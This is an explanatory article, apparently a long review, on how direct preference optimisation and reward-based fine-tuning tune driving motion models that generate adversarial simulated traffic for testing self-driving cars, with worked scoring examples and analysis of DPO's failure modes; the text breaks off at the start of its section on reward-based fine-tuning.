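# Direct preference optimisation and reward-based fine-tuning for driving models with competing objectives

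## Adversarial driving scenarios and their competing goals

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reward-based fine-tuning both adjust a machine-learning model after its main training. DPO takes two outputs for the same situation, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse. Reward-based fine-tuning is a form of reinforcement learning. A scoring function gives each of the model's outputs a numerical score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Both methods became prominent through their use in language models. Researchers in autonomous driving now apply them to models that generate the movements of cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and to the planners that steer self-driving vehicles.

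A driving model usually has to serve several goals that can conflict. The conflict is sharpest in adversarial scenario generation, where developers build a simulated road user, the adversary, to make a self-driving system fail. The self-driving system being tested or trained is called the ego. A useful adversary endangers the ego while staying on the road and driving as a real person might. These goals conflict because the most dangerous trajectories (vehicles' paths and their timing) are often ones that no real driver would produce.

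### Why developers generate dangerous scenes

Serious danger is rare on real roads, so ordinary driving is a slow way to find out how a self-driving system copes with it. The simplest way to estimate a crash rate is to run many tests in ordinary traffic and calculate the fraction that end in a crash. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, point out that this method is severely inefficient when crashes are rare. If one test in a million ends in a crash, ten million tests yield only about ten crashes, too few for a reliable estimate. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, put the distance needed to evaluate a vehicle this way at hundreds of millions of miles. Large fleets are now approaching such distances. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless cars in several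 US cities, reported nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles in February 2026. But a new version of the software would in principle need a new count. Waymo also drives its system through billions of simulated miles.

Rarity makes learning harder as well as measurement. A neural network improves by following a gradient, which is an estimate, made from a batch of data, of how its parameters should change. When only the dangerous moments carry useful information, the rest of the batch adds noise. Under simplifying assumptions, Liu and Feng prove that if dangerous events have probability 10^−r, the variance of the gradient is at least 10^r times what it would be if the estimate used the dangerous events alone, or at least a million times for one-in-a-million events. The problem also gets worse as the system becomes safer, because it fails less often and so supplies fewer failures to learn from.

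Developers therefore make the dangerous scenes themselves. Waymo's simulator can generate a broken-down truck that faces the wrong way and blocks the road. Most academic work changes only one vehicle in a recorded scene. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) state the task as an optimisation problem. Given a logged scene and the logged trajectory of one road user near the ego vehicle, they seek the change to that trajectory that maximises some objective while the result remains valid. The scoring formulas below come from their generator, SAGE.

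What the objective should contain depends on how the scenes will be used. A stress test looks for the ego's limits, so an extreme scene can be useful even if it would almost never happen. For training, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Attacks to Curricula* that a scene must be hard but solvable, meaning that at least one driving policy could get through it safely. If a crash is unavoidable, the ego receives a large negative reward whatever it does, so it can't learn which action was better and tends to become over-cautious everywhere, including in normal traffic. A plausible scene can still be unsolvable. In a rear-end collision from a blind spot, for example, the other car may be driving normally and the ego may still have no way to avoid the crash.

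Improving performance on one goal tends to worsen it on another. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation*, a 2026 paper on generating whole traffic scenes, notes that a purely adversarial objective can produce unrealistic behaviour, while strict realism constraints may weaken the attack. Nie and colleagues give examples of unrealistic behaviour, such as cars that spin on the spot or make kinematically impossible turns to intercept the ego vehicle. An attack success rate therefore means little by itself. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) addresses this by testing earlier generators under several settings, including a single candidate per scene, a search over four candidates for the most damaging one, and stricter realism penalties. The comparison also includes a deliberately aggressive search as an upper bound on raw attack strength.

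### Motion models and their data

In most current work, the adversary's trajectory comes from a motion model, which takes the road map and the recent movements of everyone in the scene and returns a probability distribution over what the road users will do next. It returns a distribution because more than one future is possible. For example, a car approaching a junction may turn or go straight on, and a good model assigns probability to both.

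Models differ in how they represent a trajectory. DenseTNT, the model that SAGE starts from, scores many possible end points and completes trajectories for the promising ones, producing a set of candidates, each with a confidence. *MotionLM* (2023) treats forecasting as language modelling, with short movements in place of words. Similarly, *Adv-BMT* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) divides acceleration and yaw rate (the speed at which a vehicle's heading turns) into 33 levels each, giving 1,089 possible moves, and chooses one move for each half-second. The probability of a whole trajectory is then the product of the probabilities of its moves, sixteen of them for eight seconds of driving. Fine-tuning depends on this probability, because making a trajectory more likely requires knowing how likely it is under the current model.

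Much of the research uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. In *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) collected more than 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, or more than 570 hours, sampled ten times a second in six US cities. They searched a far larger body of driving for merges, lane changes, unprotected turns and close passes, because vehicles usually drive straight at constant speed. They cut windows of 91 time steps from each scene, which give a model about one second of history and eight seconds of future to predict.

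Many researchers test how an altered trajectory affects the ego in the *MetaDrive* (2021) simulator, which can generate road scenes by rule or rebuild them from recorded traffic. The SAGE experiments run each of 370 Waymo scenes twice in MetaDrive. In the first run, the ego drives through the unaltered scene and the simulator records its path. The generator then designs an adversarial trajectory against that path, and the second run replays the scene with the adversary in it. An ego that can react may brake or swerve in the second run, so an attack that seems certain to hit the ego on its recorded path can miss.

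### Why developers tune a pretrained model

Motion models learn by imitating what real road users did in the logs, which teaches them how vehicles keep their lanes, slow for bends and leave gaps. It does not teach them how to cause crashes because, as Liu, Peng and colleagues note, safety-critical scenes are largely missing from real-world datasets. An adversary can instead be trained from scratch with reinforcement learning, but it then has to learn ordinary driving while being rewarded for collisions. Nie and colleagues warn that reinforcement-learning adversaries tend to earn their reward through erratic, rule-breaking movements unless the reward is designed very carefully. Starting from a pretrained motion model keeps the driving knowledge, so the adversary only has to learn the new goal.

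The same scheme serves different purposes. *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) used it to reduce collisions in simulated traffic, and noted that a different reward could encourage adversarial behaviour instead. *Apollo World* (2026) trains its traffic agents in three stages: imitation of recorded motion, supervised training on histories the model has generated, and reinforcement learning with explicit objectives against collisions.

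That middle stage addresses a known weakness of imitation. A model trained only on recorded human driving makes a small error, which puts it in a slightly unfamiliar position, where it makes a larger one. This happens in closed-loop use, where a vehicle's actions change what it meets next, but open-loop evaluation against a fixed recording doesn't reveal it. In *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of such refinements, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add that imitation losses miss qualities people care about. For example, a trajectory with harsh braking and acceleration can be as close to an expert's as a smooth one.

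More imitation data may not close the gap. OpenDriveLab, a research group, reports from its World Engine project that planners' performance on rare dangerous cases levels off quickly as pretraining data grows. Further training of a model built on 50,000 scenes improved it as much as about fourteen times more pretraining data would. This figure is for planners and may not carry over to motion models, but the direction agrees with Liu and Feng's argument about rare events.

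During fine-tuning, developers keep a frozen copy of the pretrained motion model, the reference model, and hold the tuned model close to it.

### How SAGE scores a trajectory

SAGE grades an adversary's trajectory with two numerical scores and one yes-or-no test. The adversarial reward measures danger to the ego. If the two vehicles' outlines first overlap at time t within a future of length T, the reward is

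10(1 − t/T),

so an immediate collision would earn 10 and a collision at the very end would earn nothing. Nie and colleagues reward early collisions because these are typically harder to avoid. If the vehicles never touch, the reward is

exp(−0.2d),

where d is the smallest distance in metres between the centres of the two vehicles. This second formula gives partial credit for near misses, so that a trajectory which almost works scores higher than one that passes 50 metres away.

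The two formulas can give a near miss a higher reward than a collision. A collision in the last twentieth of the window earns at most 0.5, while a near miss with the centres 3 metres apart earns 0.55. Neither impact speed nor fault affects the reward. It is a usable proxy for danger, but an adversary tuned on it will learn to maximise the reward rather than danger itself.

The realism penalty has a kinematic and a behavioural part, and lower is better. Both use a smooth function that stays small while a quantity x lies below a threshold and rises almost in a straight line above it:

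S(x, threshold) = log(1 + exp(|x| − threshold)).

The kinematic part applies S every tenth of a second to longitudinal acceleration (threshold 7 m/s²), lateral acceleration (6 m/s²) and yaw rate (0.8 radians per second). It multiplies each result by 5 and averages over the trajectory. The thresholds are generous, since 7 m/s² is already very hard braking. At 10 m/s², the longitudinal acceleration term contributes about 15 for that time step.

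The behavioural part targets manoeuvres that look wrong as a whole. One term is 5 times S applied to the total change of heading, with a threshold of π radians (a half-turn). The other is 3 times the average of yaw rate divided by speed, which is large for cars that rotate while barely moving. A car turning at 0.8 radians per second adds 0.24 through this term at 10 metres per second, but 24 at 0.1 metres per second.

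Because S never reaches zero, even perfect driving carries a penalty. A car that holds a straight line at constant speed gets about 1.87 from the kinematic part and 0.21 from the behavioural part, for a minimum of roughly 2.1. Differences between trajectories are therefore more informative than the raw totals.

Feasibility is the yes-or-no test, on the reasoning that driving through a building should make a trajectory invalid rather than slightly worse. A trajectory fails if the vehicle's outline ever crosses an impassable line, such as the road edge, or overlaps a bystander vehicle, and otherwise passes.

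### What "realistic" can mean

SAGE's realism penalty consists of rules about physics and manoeuvres. Other researchers measure realism statistically, which can give different results.

One statistical approach measures likelihood. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explains that the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public benchmark for traffic simulators, estimates how probable real driving is under the simulator. The evaluator takes 32 simulated versions of a scene, builds histograms of features such as speed, distance to the nearest object and distance to the road edge, and looks up where the recorded future falls in them. Adversarial work often considers instead how probable the generated trajectory is under a prior, meaning a pretrained model of normal traffic.

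Another approach measures the distance between the distribution of speeds or accelerations across many generated trajectories and the corresponding distribution in logged traffic. Nie and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far one distribution's mass must move to match the other. Liu, Peng and colleagues use a measure from the Jensen–Shannon family, which is zero for identical distributions. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) reports both likelihoods and distances as complementary evidence.

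The measures give conflicting results. Nie and colleagues compared SAGE at its most aggressive setting with CAT, an earlier method that samples candidates from a pretrained motion model and picks the one most likely to hit the ego. In this test, the ego replayed its recorded path. SAGE had a much lower behavioural penalty (1.43 against 8.94) and a lower kinematic penalty (2.48 against 3.14). But its trajectories were further from logged traffic in acceleration (2.10 against 1.56) and speed (8.09 against 7.23), though closer in yaw rate.

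Nie and colleagues attribute this to SAGE finding coherent but statistically rare manoeuvres. That may hold for acceleration, where the distance grows as the attack gets stronger, but it does not fit speed, where SAGE's distance is largest, at 9.31, when the generator gives no weight to attacking. SAGE was also tuned to lower this penalty, which may explain its low score. That score is therefore weaker evidence of realism than a low score on a measure SAGE was not trained on.

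A second disagreement concerns CAT and SEAL, another earlier generator, which uses a learned score and a repertoire of human-like driving skills. SEAL is more realistic by SAGE's penalties, with a behavioural figure of 3.02 against CAT's 8.94. In Liu, Peng and colleagues' tests, CAT is closer to logged traffic, at 0.137 against SEAL's 0.239 for speed and 0.480 against 0.561 for acceleration. The two teams used different selections of Waymo scenes, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but a ranking taken from one table would not hold in the other.

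Likelihoods can also fail for purely mathematical reasons. *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) found that scoring the number of vehicles entering a scene by likelihood wrongly ranked scenes that no vehicle entered highest, and replaced that score with a Jensen–Shannon measure.

### Four trajectories and a weighted sum

A hypothetical example illustrates the conflict between goals. The ego vehicle is driving along a city street with a second car in the next lane, and a motion model proposes four possible futures for that car over the next eight seconds.

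- In A the car swerves violently and hits the ego after 3.2 seconds. The reward is 10(1 − 3.2/8) = 6.0 and the penalty is 5.0.
- In B it cuts in at a believable rate and hits the ego after 5.6 seconds, for a reward of 3.0 and a penalty of 1.0.
- In C it drifts towards the ego and passes with the centres 3 metres apart. The reward is exp(−0.6), or 0.55, and the penalty is 0.3.
- In D it moves smoothly but cuts across a traffic island, and it hits the ego after only 1.6 seconds. The reward is 8.0 and the penalty 1.0, but the trajectory leaves the road and is infeasible.

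The penalties here count only the excess over the floor of 2.1. All trajectories share that floor, so leaving it out changes no ranking.

The usual way to choose among such candidates is scalarisation, which combines several objectives into one score by a weighted sum. If the adversarial reward has weight w and the realism penalty has weight 1 − w, the score is w × reward − (1 − w) × penalty.

| Trajectory | Reward | Penalty | Feasible | Score at 0.9/0.1 | Score at 0.5/0.5 | Score at 0.1/0.9 |
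|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 5.0 | yes | 4.90 | 0.50 | −3.90 |
| B | 3.0 | 1.0 | yes | 2.60 | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.3 | yes | 0.46 | 0.12 | −0.22 |
| D | 8.0 | 1.0 | no | 7.10 | 3.50 | −0.10 |

With weights of 0.9 for attack and 0.1 for realism, the feasible trajectories rank A, B, C. With equal weights the order is B, A, C, and with 0.1 for attack and 0.9 for realism it is C, B, A. B ranks first when the attack weight is between about 0.22 and 0.57, A ranks first above that range, and C ranks first below it.

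The two scores have different scales, so equal weights do not make them equally important. If a developer doubled the multipliers inside the realism penalty, every penalty in the table would double, and A would fall from second place to last with the weights still at 0.5 each.

D ranks first at all three weightings even though it leaves the road. One remedy is to add a penalty for leaving the road as a third term in the sum, but the size it needs depends on the other terms and their weights. To rank D last, the weighted penalty must exceed 6.6 with weights of 0.9/0.1, 3.4 with equal weights and 3.8 with weights of 0.1/0.9. Nie and colleagues object that such a sum mixes preferences, which can be traded off, with constraints, which cannot. A very large penalty would still put D last at all three weightings, but a method that learns from the size of the scores would then learn mostly from that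 penalty.

The Pareto front describes the choice without fixing any weights. It is the set of solutions in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. A, B and C all lie on it, and each step from C to B to A increases danger and reduces realism. If D were admissible, it would remove both A and B from the front, since it has a higher reward than either and a penalty no higher. The feasibility test therefore affects which solutions are on the front before anyone weighs danger against realism.

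A weighted sum picks out one point on the front, and some points cannot be reached with any weights. For example, another feasible trajectory with reward 1.5 and penalty 0.7 would belong to the front, because none of A, B and C beats it on both scores, but no choice of w would rank it first. A model tuned on one weighted sum is similarly limited to a single compromise, and a developer who wants another must normally tune again.

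### Expected reward minus a KL penalty

Choosing the best of four candidates leaves the motion model as it was. Fine-tuning changes the model, so that good candidates become more common in the first place. DPO and reward-based fine-tuning start from the same objective for doing this:

maximise E[r(τ)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

Here π_θ is the tuned model, π_ref is the reference model, τ is a trajectory drawn from the tuned model for a given scene, and r is its score, for instance the weighted sum above. The first term is the average score. The second is the KL penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π_θ(τ)/π_ref(τ)) over the tuned model's trajectories. The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the tuned model gives more probability to trajectories that are improbable under the reference model. The constant β sets how strongly the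 tuned model is penalised for moving away from the reference model.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) derives this objective for ADV-0, a system that trains ego and adversary against each other, with the negative of the ego's own driving reward as r. The best possible solution has a simple form:

π*(τ) = π_ref(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The optimum is the traffic prior, reweighted in favour of high scores. At equal weights B scores 0.5 more than A. If the reference model gives the two equal probability, the optimum makes B about 2.7 times as likely as A when β is 0.5, and about 148 times as likely when β is 0.1.

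The KL penalty also acts as a realism term, but it overlaps only partly with SAGE's. A car that halts for no reason in an empty lane can do so gently, with hardly any kinematic penalty, and still be very improbable under the reference model. An emergency stop that appears in the logs may have a large kinematic penalty but be more probable under that model. Neither term rules out D. The exponential is never zero, so if the reference model gives D any probability, the optimum does too. At equal weights and a β of 0.5, the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of D over B by 148.

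Nobody can sample from this optimum directly, because Z is a sum over every possible trajectory. Reward-based fine-tuning approaches the optimum by drawing trajectories from the current model, scoring them and adjusting the model step by step. DPO uses the formula for the optimum to avoid that loop, and requires only pairs of trajectories labelled to show which is better.

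## How direct preference optimisation trains on ranked pairs

The formula for the optimum takes a score for every trajectory and gives the best model. It can also be rearranged to take a model and give the scores for which that model would be best. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the rearranged formula to train language models on pairs of responses without first fitting a reward model.

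### From the optimum to a classification loss

Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the score gives

r(τ) = β · log(π*(τ)/π_ref(τ)) + β · log Z.

The first term compares the trajectory's probability under the optimal model with its probability under the reference model. The second term is unknown because it contains Z, but it is the same for all trajectories in a scene, so it cancels when we subtract the scores of two trajectories from the same scene.

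The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of pairwise choice, depends only on such differences. It assumes that each option has a hidden strength and that a judge picks the stronger option more often, but not always:

P(τ_w preferred to τ_l) = σ(r(τ_w) − r(τ_l)).

Here τ_w is the preferred trajectory and τ_l is the rejected one. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns the difference between their scores into a probability, so equal scores give a probability of one half. In the worked example at equal weights, B scores 1.00, A scores 0.50 and C scores 0.12. A judge who followed this model would prefer B to A in 62% of comparisons and B to C in 71%.

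Putting the expression for r into the Bradley–Terry formula removes Z and leaves only probabilities under the two models. Rafailov and colleagues then replace the unknown optimum π* with the model in training, π_θ, and choose its parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(m), where m = β · [log(π_θ(τ_w)/π_ref(τ_w)) − log(π_θ(τ_l)/π_ref(τ_l))].

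The margin m measures how far the tuned model has shifted towards the preferred trajectory and away from the rejected one, relative to the reference model. The loss has the same form as the loss for a classifier that picks the better of two items. Training needs no new samples, so a developer can prepare all the pairs in advance.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* applies the same derivation to driving and reaches a loss of the same form for ADV-0's adversary. The preferred trajectory in each pair is the one that gives the ego vehicle the lower estimated return.

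### Where the trajectory probabilities come from

Computing m requires the probability of each trajectory under both the tuned model and the reference model. These probabilities are easier to compute for some types of motion model than for others.

Token-based models give this probability exactly, as the product of the probabilities of the trajectory's moves. Tian and Goel (2025), in *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback*, use the logarithm of this product in a DPO-like loss for a version of MotionLM that moves up to 128 road users at once. Their loss also includes a discount factor that can give later moves less weight. Because the moves' probabilities are multiplied together, if tuning makes each of sixteen moves 10% more probable, the whole trajectory becomes about 4.6 times as probable.

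Goal-scoring models such as DenseTNT score possible end points. In one comparison, Nie and colleagues use these scores to approximate trajectory probability, so two trajectories that reach the same end point by different paths count as equally probable. A loss built only on such scores can change which end points the model favours, but it gives no direct signal about how the car should get there. Gradients cannot pass through the filtering step that DenseTNT uses to select its final candidates, so Nie and colleagues bypass it and take the top-scoring candidates directly.

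DPO is harder to apply to diffusion models because they refine random noise into a trajectory over many steps, and there is no simple formula for the probability of the result. Developers usually compare errors instead. They add noise to a trajectory and use the tuned model and the reference model separately to remove it. If the tuned model makes the smaller error, the trajectory counts as more probable under that model. This estimates a bound on the likelihood, so the derivation above holds only approximately. Nie and colleagues cite work by Yu and colleagues (2025) that applied DPO to a diffusion model of traffic scenes.

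### The first gradient step ignores the size of the gap

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π_θ(τ_w) − ∇ log π_θ(τ_l)].

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, making the preferred trajectory more likely relative to the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) weights the pair. It is close to 1 when the model ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that language models could degenerate without this factor.

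The scores determine which trajectory in a pair is τ_w and which is τ_l, but they do not appear in the gradient. At the first step the tuned model is identical to the reference model, so m is zero and every pair has weight one half. B's score is 0.88 higher than C's and 0.50 higher than A's, yet both pairs have the same weight. This would still be true if A scored 0.99, almost level with B.

Suppose the developer has removed the infeasible D, and the reference model gives A, B and C a probability of one third each. Suppose also that the model has one adjustable number for each trajectory and converts these numbers into probabilities. Training on the pairs B over A and B over C raises B's number by two units and lowers A's and C's by one unit each. A and C therefore stay equally probable however long training continues, whereas A would be about twice as probable as C under the KL-penalised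 optimum with a β of 0.5.

Adding the pair A over C restores the order, but only by counting wins. B has two wins, A has a win and a loss, and C has two losses. Later in training the pairs get different weights, but these depend on how far the model has already moved on each pair, not on the original gap.

The lost information can be useful. In *Exploring Text-to-Motion Generation with Human Preference*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) generated 3,528 pairs of human-body movements from text descriptions. Six graduate students chose the better movement in each pair and rated how strongly they preferred it, from "negligibly better" to "much better", or skipped the pair if both movements had failed. Sheng and colleagues found that much of the improvement in how well movements matched their descriptions came from pairs where the preference was strong. The size of the effect may differ for computed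 scores and cars, since this study used human judgements of body movements.

### Labels computed from a score are never noisy

When people label the pairs, their disagreements can put the size of the gap back. Suppose that many judges compare B with A and a fraction p of them prefer B. Averaged over their labels, the net push towards B is proportional to

p · σ(−m) − (1 − p) · σ(m) = p − σ(m).

Training stops changing the pair's margin m when σ(m) equals p. If the judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, p is 0.62 and training stops at a margin of 0.5, which is the gap between the two scores. Training can recover the size of this gap because 38% of the judges preferred A.

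A scoring formula always gives the same answer when it compares B with A, so p is 1 and the push 1 − σ(m) stays positive at every finite margin. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.69 at a margin of 0 to 0.47 at 0.5, 0.13 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. Nothing in the loss indicates that training should stop at a margin of 0.5.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if one option always wins, the Bradley–Terry model can fit the data only with an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy then gives the losing option zero probability, whatever the value of β. The KL penalty therefore weakens as preferences become more certain, and has no effect when they are completely certain. DPO is equivalent to KL-penalised reward maximisation only when the best-fitting rewards are finite.

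Small datasets of human preferences can have the same problem by chance. If 80% of people prefer one response, three independent labellers will all choose it about half the time. Collecting more human labels would reveal the disagreement, but recomputing a score only repeats the first label.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also tested the argument on a model with three possible actions. They trained on one pair for each combination of actions, ranked consistently, as in B over A, A over C and B over C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all the probability on the top action at every regularisation strength they tried. They note that the reverse case is more common in real data, because an action that appears only once or twice may never win a comparison, and DPO then drives its probability to zero. It would do the same to a reasonable trajectory that happened to appear only as the loser.

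How much this matters for an adversary depends on β. At a β of 0.5, the KL-penalised optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.24, 0.65 and 0.11, whereas unlimited DPO training would push B's probability towards 1. Nie and colleagues use a β of 0.05, at which the optimum makes B about 22,000 times as probable as A, so the two targets are almost the same in this scene. They would still differ greatly if two scores were nearly tied. If A scored 0.99, the optimum at a β of 0.05 would make B only 1.2 times as probable as A, while DPO would still push A's probability towards zero.

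Certainty is also the right outcome for some pairs. If a developer ranks B above D because D leaves the road, they want D's probability to go to zero, and a finite score gap would prevent that. Certainty is a problem for trade-offs such as danger against realism, where the losing trajectory is still acceptable.

A scorer's errors would supply the missing information only if they became more frequent as the gap shrinks, at the rate the Bradley–Terry formula gives. ADV-0 labels its pairs with a quick geometric estimate of the ego's return, which agrees with full simulation on about 80% of pairs. There is no particular reason to expect the estimate's errors to follow the Bradley–Terry rate.

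### A fixed target, early stopping and limited models

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a different loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which has a minimum even when labels are certain. For one pair it is

(h − 1/(2β))², where h = m/β.

Here h is the DPO log-ratio without the factor β. IPO penalises the model for exceeding the target as well as for falling short of it. At a β of 0.5 the target is 1, so training on a single pair stops when the ratio of the preferred trajectory's probability to the rejected one's has grown by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

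The targets for the example's three pairs cannot all be met, because the log-ratio between B and C is the sum of the log-ratios between B and A and between A and C. The best fit sets each of the two smaller log-ratios to 2/3. The table compares the resulting probabilities, for a uniform reference and a β of 0.5, with those of the KL-penalised optimum and DPO.

| Training target | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
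| KL-penalised optimum | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| DPO without a stopping point | towards 0 | towards 1 | towards 0 |
| IPO | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| KL-penalised optimum if A scored 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| IPO if A scored 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

IPO comes fairly close to the KL-penalised optimum in the original example, but the last two rows show that this is partly luck. When A's score rises to 0.99, the optimum treats A and B almost equally. IPO's result does not change, because IPO restores the influence of β but not that of the gap between the scores. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO uses the same target for every pair, which strengthens the training signal for pairs with small gaps and weakens it for pairs with large ones.

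Early stopping is a simpler remedy, though Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept it only as a partial one. During training, the margin of B over A rises through the correct value of 0.5, and a developer could in principle stop there. But the correct margin of B over C is 0.88, and the simple model trained on these two pairs always gives A and C equal probability. Stopping when B reaches a probability of 0.65 therefore leaves about 0.18 each for A and C, instead of 0.24 and 0.11. Early stopping also makes the distance from the reference model depend on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β.

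A real network cannot adjust the probabilities in each scene independently, which can also limit the margin. Suppose a network cannot tell four scenes apart, and a sharp cut-in beats a gentle one in three of them and loses in the fourth. The labels then act like noisy ones with p equal to 0.75, and the loss has a minimum at a margin of log 3, or about 1.10. This keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1, but the margin depends on which scenes the network confuses, not on the scores. A network large enough to tell the scenes apart does not have this limit.

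### The preferred trajectory can also lose probability

The DPO loss depends on the ratio between two probabilities, not on either one alone. If a developer trains only on the pair B over A, a model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.24, 0.65 and 0.11 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.024, 0.065 and 0.911. The second model produces the near miss C about nine times out of ten, although no training pair favoured C. IPO shares this weakness. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO controls the ratio between the two responses' probabilities but leaves each response free to move away from the reference model.

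In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred responses. They show that it happens even in very simple training, where they trained three language models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. Much of the lost probability went to variants of "Yes", which is harmless. But when they trained the smaller OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose.

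The effect can make training do the opposite of what was intended. Razin and colleagues used pairs of Llama 3 8B Instruct's own responses to train it to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so training often lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another very similar one.

A small calculation shows how the same thing could happen to an adversary. Suppose the model cannot adjust A, B and C separately, but scores each one as a × reward − b × penalty and converts the scores into probabilities. Both a and b start at zero, so each trajectory has a probability of one third. B has a lower reward than A and a much lower penalty, so training the model to prefer B over A makes a negative and b positive. When a reaches −0.3 and b reaches 0.4, the loss at a β of 0.5 has fallen from 0.69 to 0.25.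 A's probability has dropped to 0.02, as intended, but B's has also dropped, to 0.26, and C's has risen to 0.72. C gains because it is less dangerous and smoother than B, and so lies further in the direction from A to B. The adversary's most likely trajectory is now milder than the one it was trained to prefer.

Razin and colleagues prove a similar result for one-word answers. The words that gain the most probability are those whose internal representations align best with the difference between the representations of the preferred and rejected words. For longer responses, they found that similarity between the two responses' internal representations predicted displacement well, while the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not. Two trajectories from the same scene share a road layout, a starting position and often their first few moves, so their representations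 seem likely to be similar. But a developer could not judge the risk of displacement from the distance between the paths alone.

Researchers still disagree about the underlying cause of displacement. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes interference between pairs, where an update for one pair also changes the probability of related responses in others. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to the implicit reward, β · log(π_θ/π_ref), which the loss does not normalise over responses outside the dataset. These explanations are compatible, since interference can move probability towards unseen responses when the loss does not constrain them.

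Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) make this lack of constraint precise in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, proving that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, whose KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset scores at least as high as those inside it, the optimum of this objective gives every response in the dataset, including the preferred ones, at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference probability. This condition is easy to meet when the dataset holds only two of the thousands of possible trajectories for a scene. It may fail when a developer ranks many candidates per scene and includes the best one. The theorem describes an optimum that the loss permits, but training may not reach it.

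Whether displacement is harmful depends on where the probability goes. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO tends to degrade performance on mathematics and reasoning, where few responses are correct, so probability that leaves a correct answer can easily end up on a wrong one. Adversarial driving may be similar, because few trajectories threaten the ego vehicle while staying believable and on the road.

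Several remedies exist for language models. One adds an imitation term to the loss, which rewards a high probability for the preferred response. Razin and colleagues found that this prevented the fall in refusals, but that training only on the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses raised refusals further. Pipano and colleagues change the loss so that the effective β for a response rises as its probability falls. On a summarisation task, their version reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO. A developer can also detect the problem easily by recording log π_θ(τ_w) during training, since this value can fall while the loss and the margin both improve.

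### Pairs from conflicting objectives cancel

So far each label has come from one combined score. A developer could instead rank trajectories separately for danger and for realism and put both sets of pairs into the same dataset. This avoids choosing weights for scores with different scales, but it creates contradictory labels.

The danger score ranks the three feasible trajectories A, B, C, and the realism penalty ranks them C, B, A, so every pair appears in both orders. This is true of any two trajectories on a Pareto front with two objectives.

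The earlier formula for the net push, p − σ(m), also applies here, but p is now the share of pairs that favour a given trajectory. With equal numbers of danger and realism pairs, p is one half. The two gradients cancel at the first step, and if the model later moves away from the reference model, the net gradient pushes it back. Training leaves A, B and C at a third each, whereas a weighted sum with equal weights would have ranked B first.

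No mixture of pairs from the two rankings puts B first, because B is in the middle of both, although a weighted sum can. If three quarters of the pairs come from the danger ranking, the loss at a β of 0.5 is lowest when A has a probability of 0.79, B 0.17 and C 0.04. If three quarters come from the realism ranking, the figures for A and C swap. Contradictory labels give the loss a finite minimum, as disagreement between human judges does. But the position of that minimum depends on how many pairs each objective contributed and does not reflect how much danger is lost for a given gain in realism.

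Training on pooled pairs still teaches the model to avoid trajectories that are worse on both objectives. If a trajectory is less dangerous and less realistic than B, both rankings place it below B, so training consistently lowers its probability relative to B's. Among the remaining trajectories, the model's choice stays close to the reference model's.

Combining the scores before ranking removes contradictions within a scene, but similar ones can arise between scenes. A hard cut-in may rank first in a scene where the alternatives are harmless and last in one where a smoother attack is available. Both scenes train the same network, so an update from one also affects the other. Razin and colleagues show that a response's probability falls further when it is also the rejected response for other prompts, and that adding pairs can lower it further even when their preferences do not contradict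 each other.

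## How reward-based fine-tuning trains on scores

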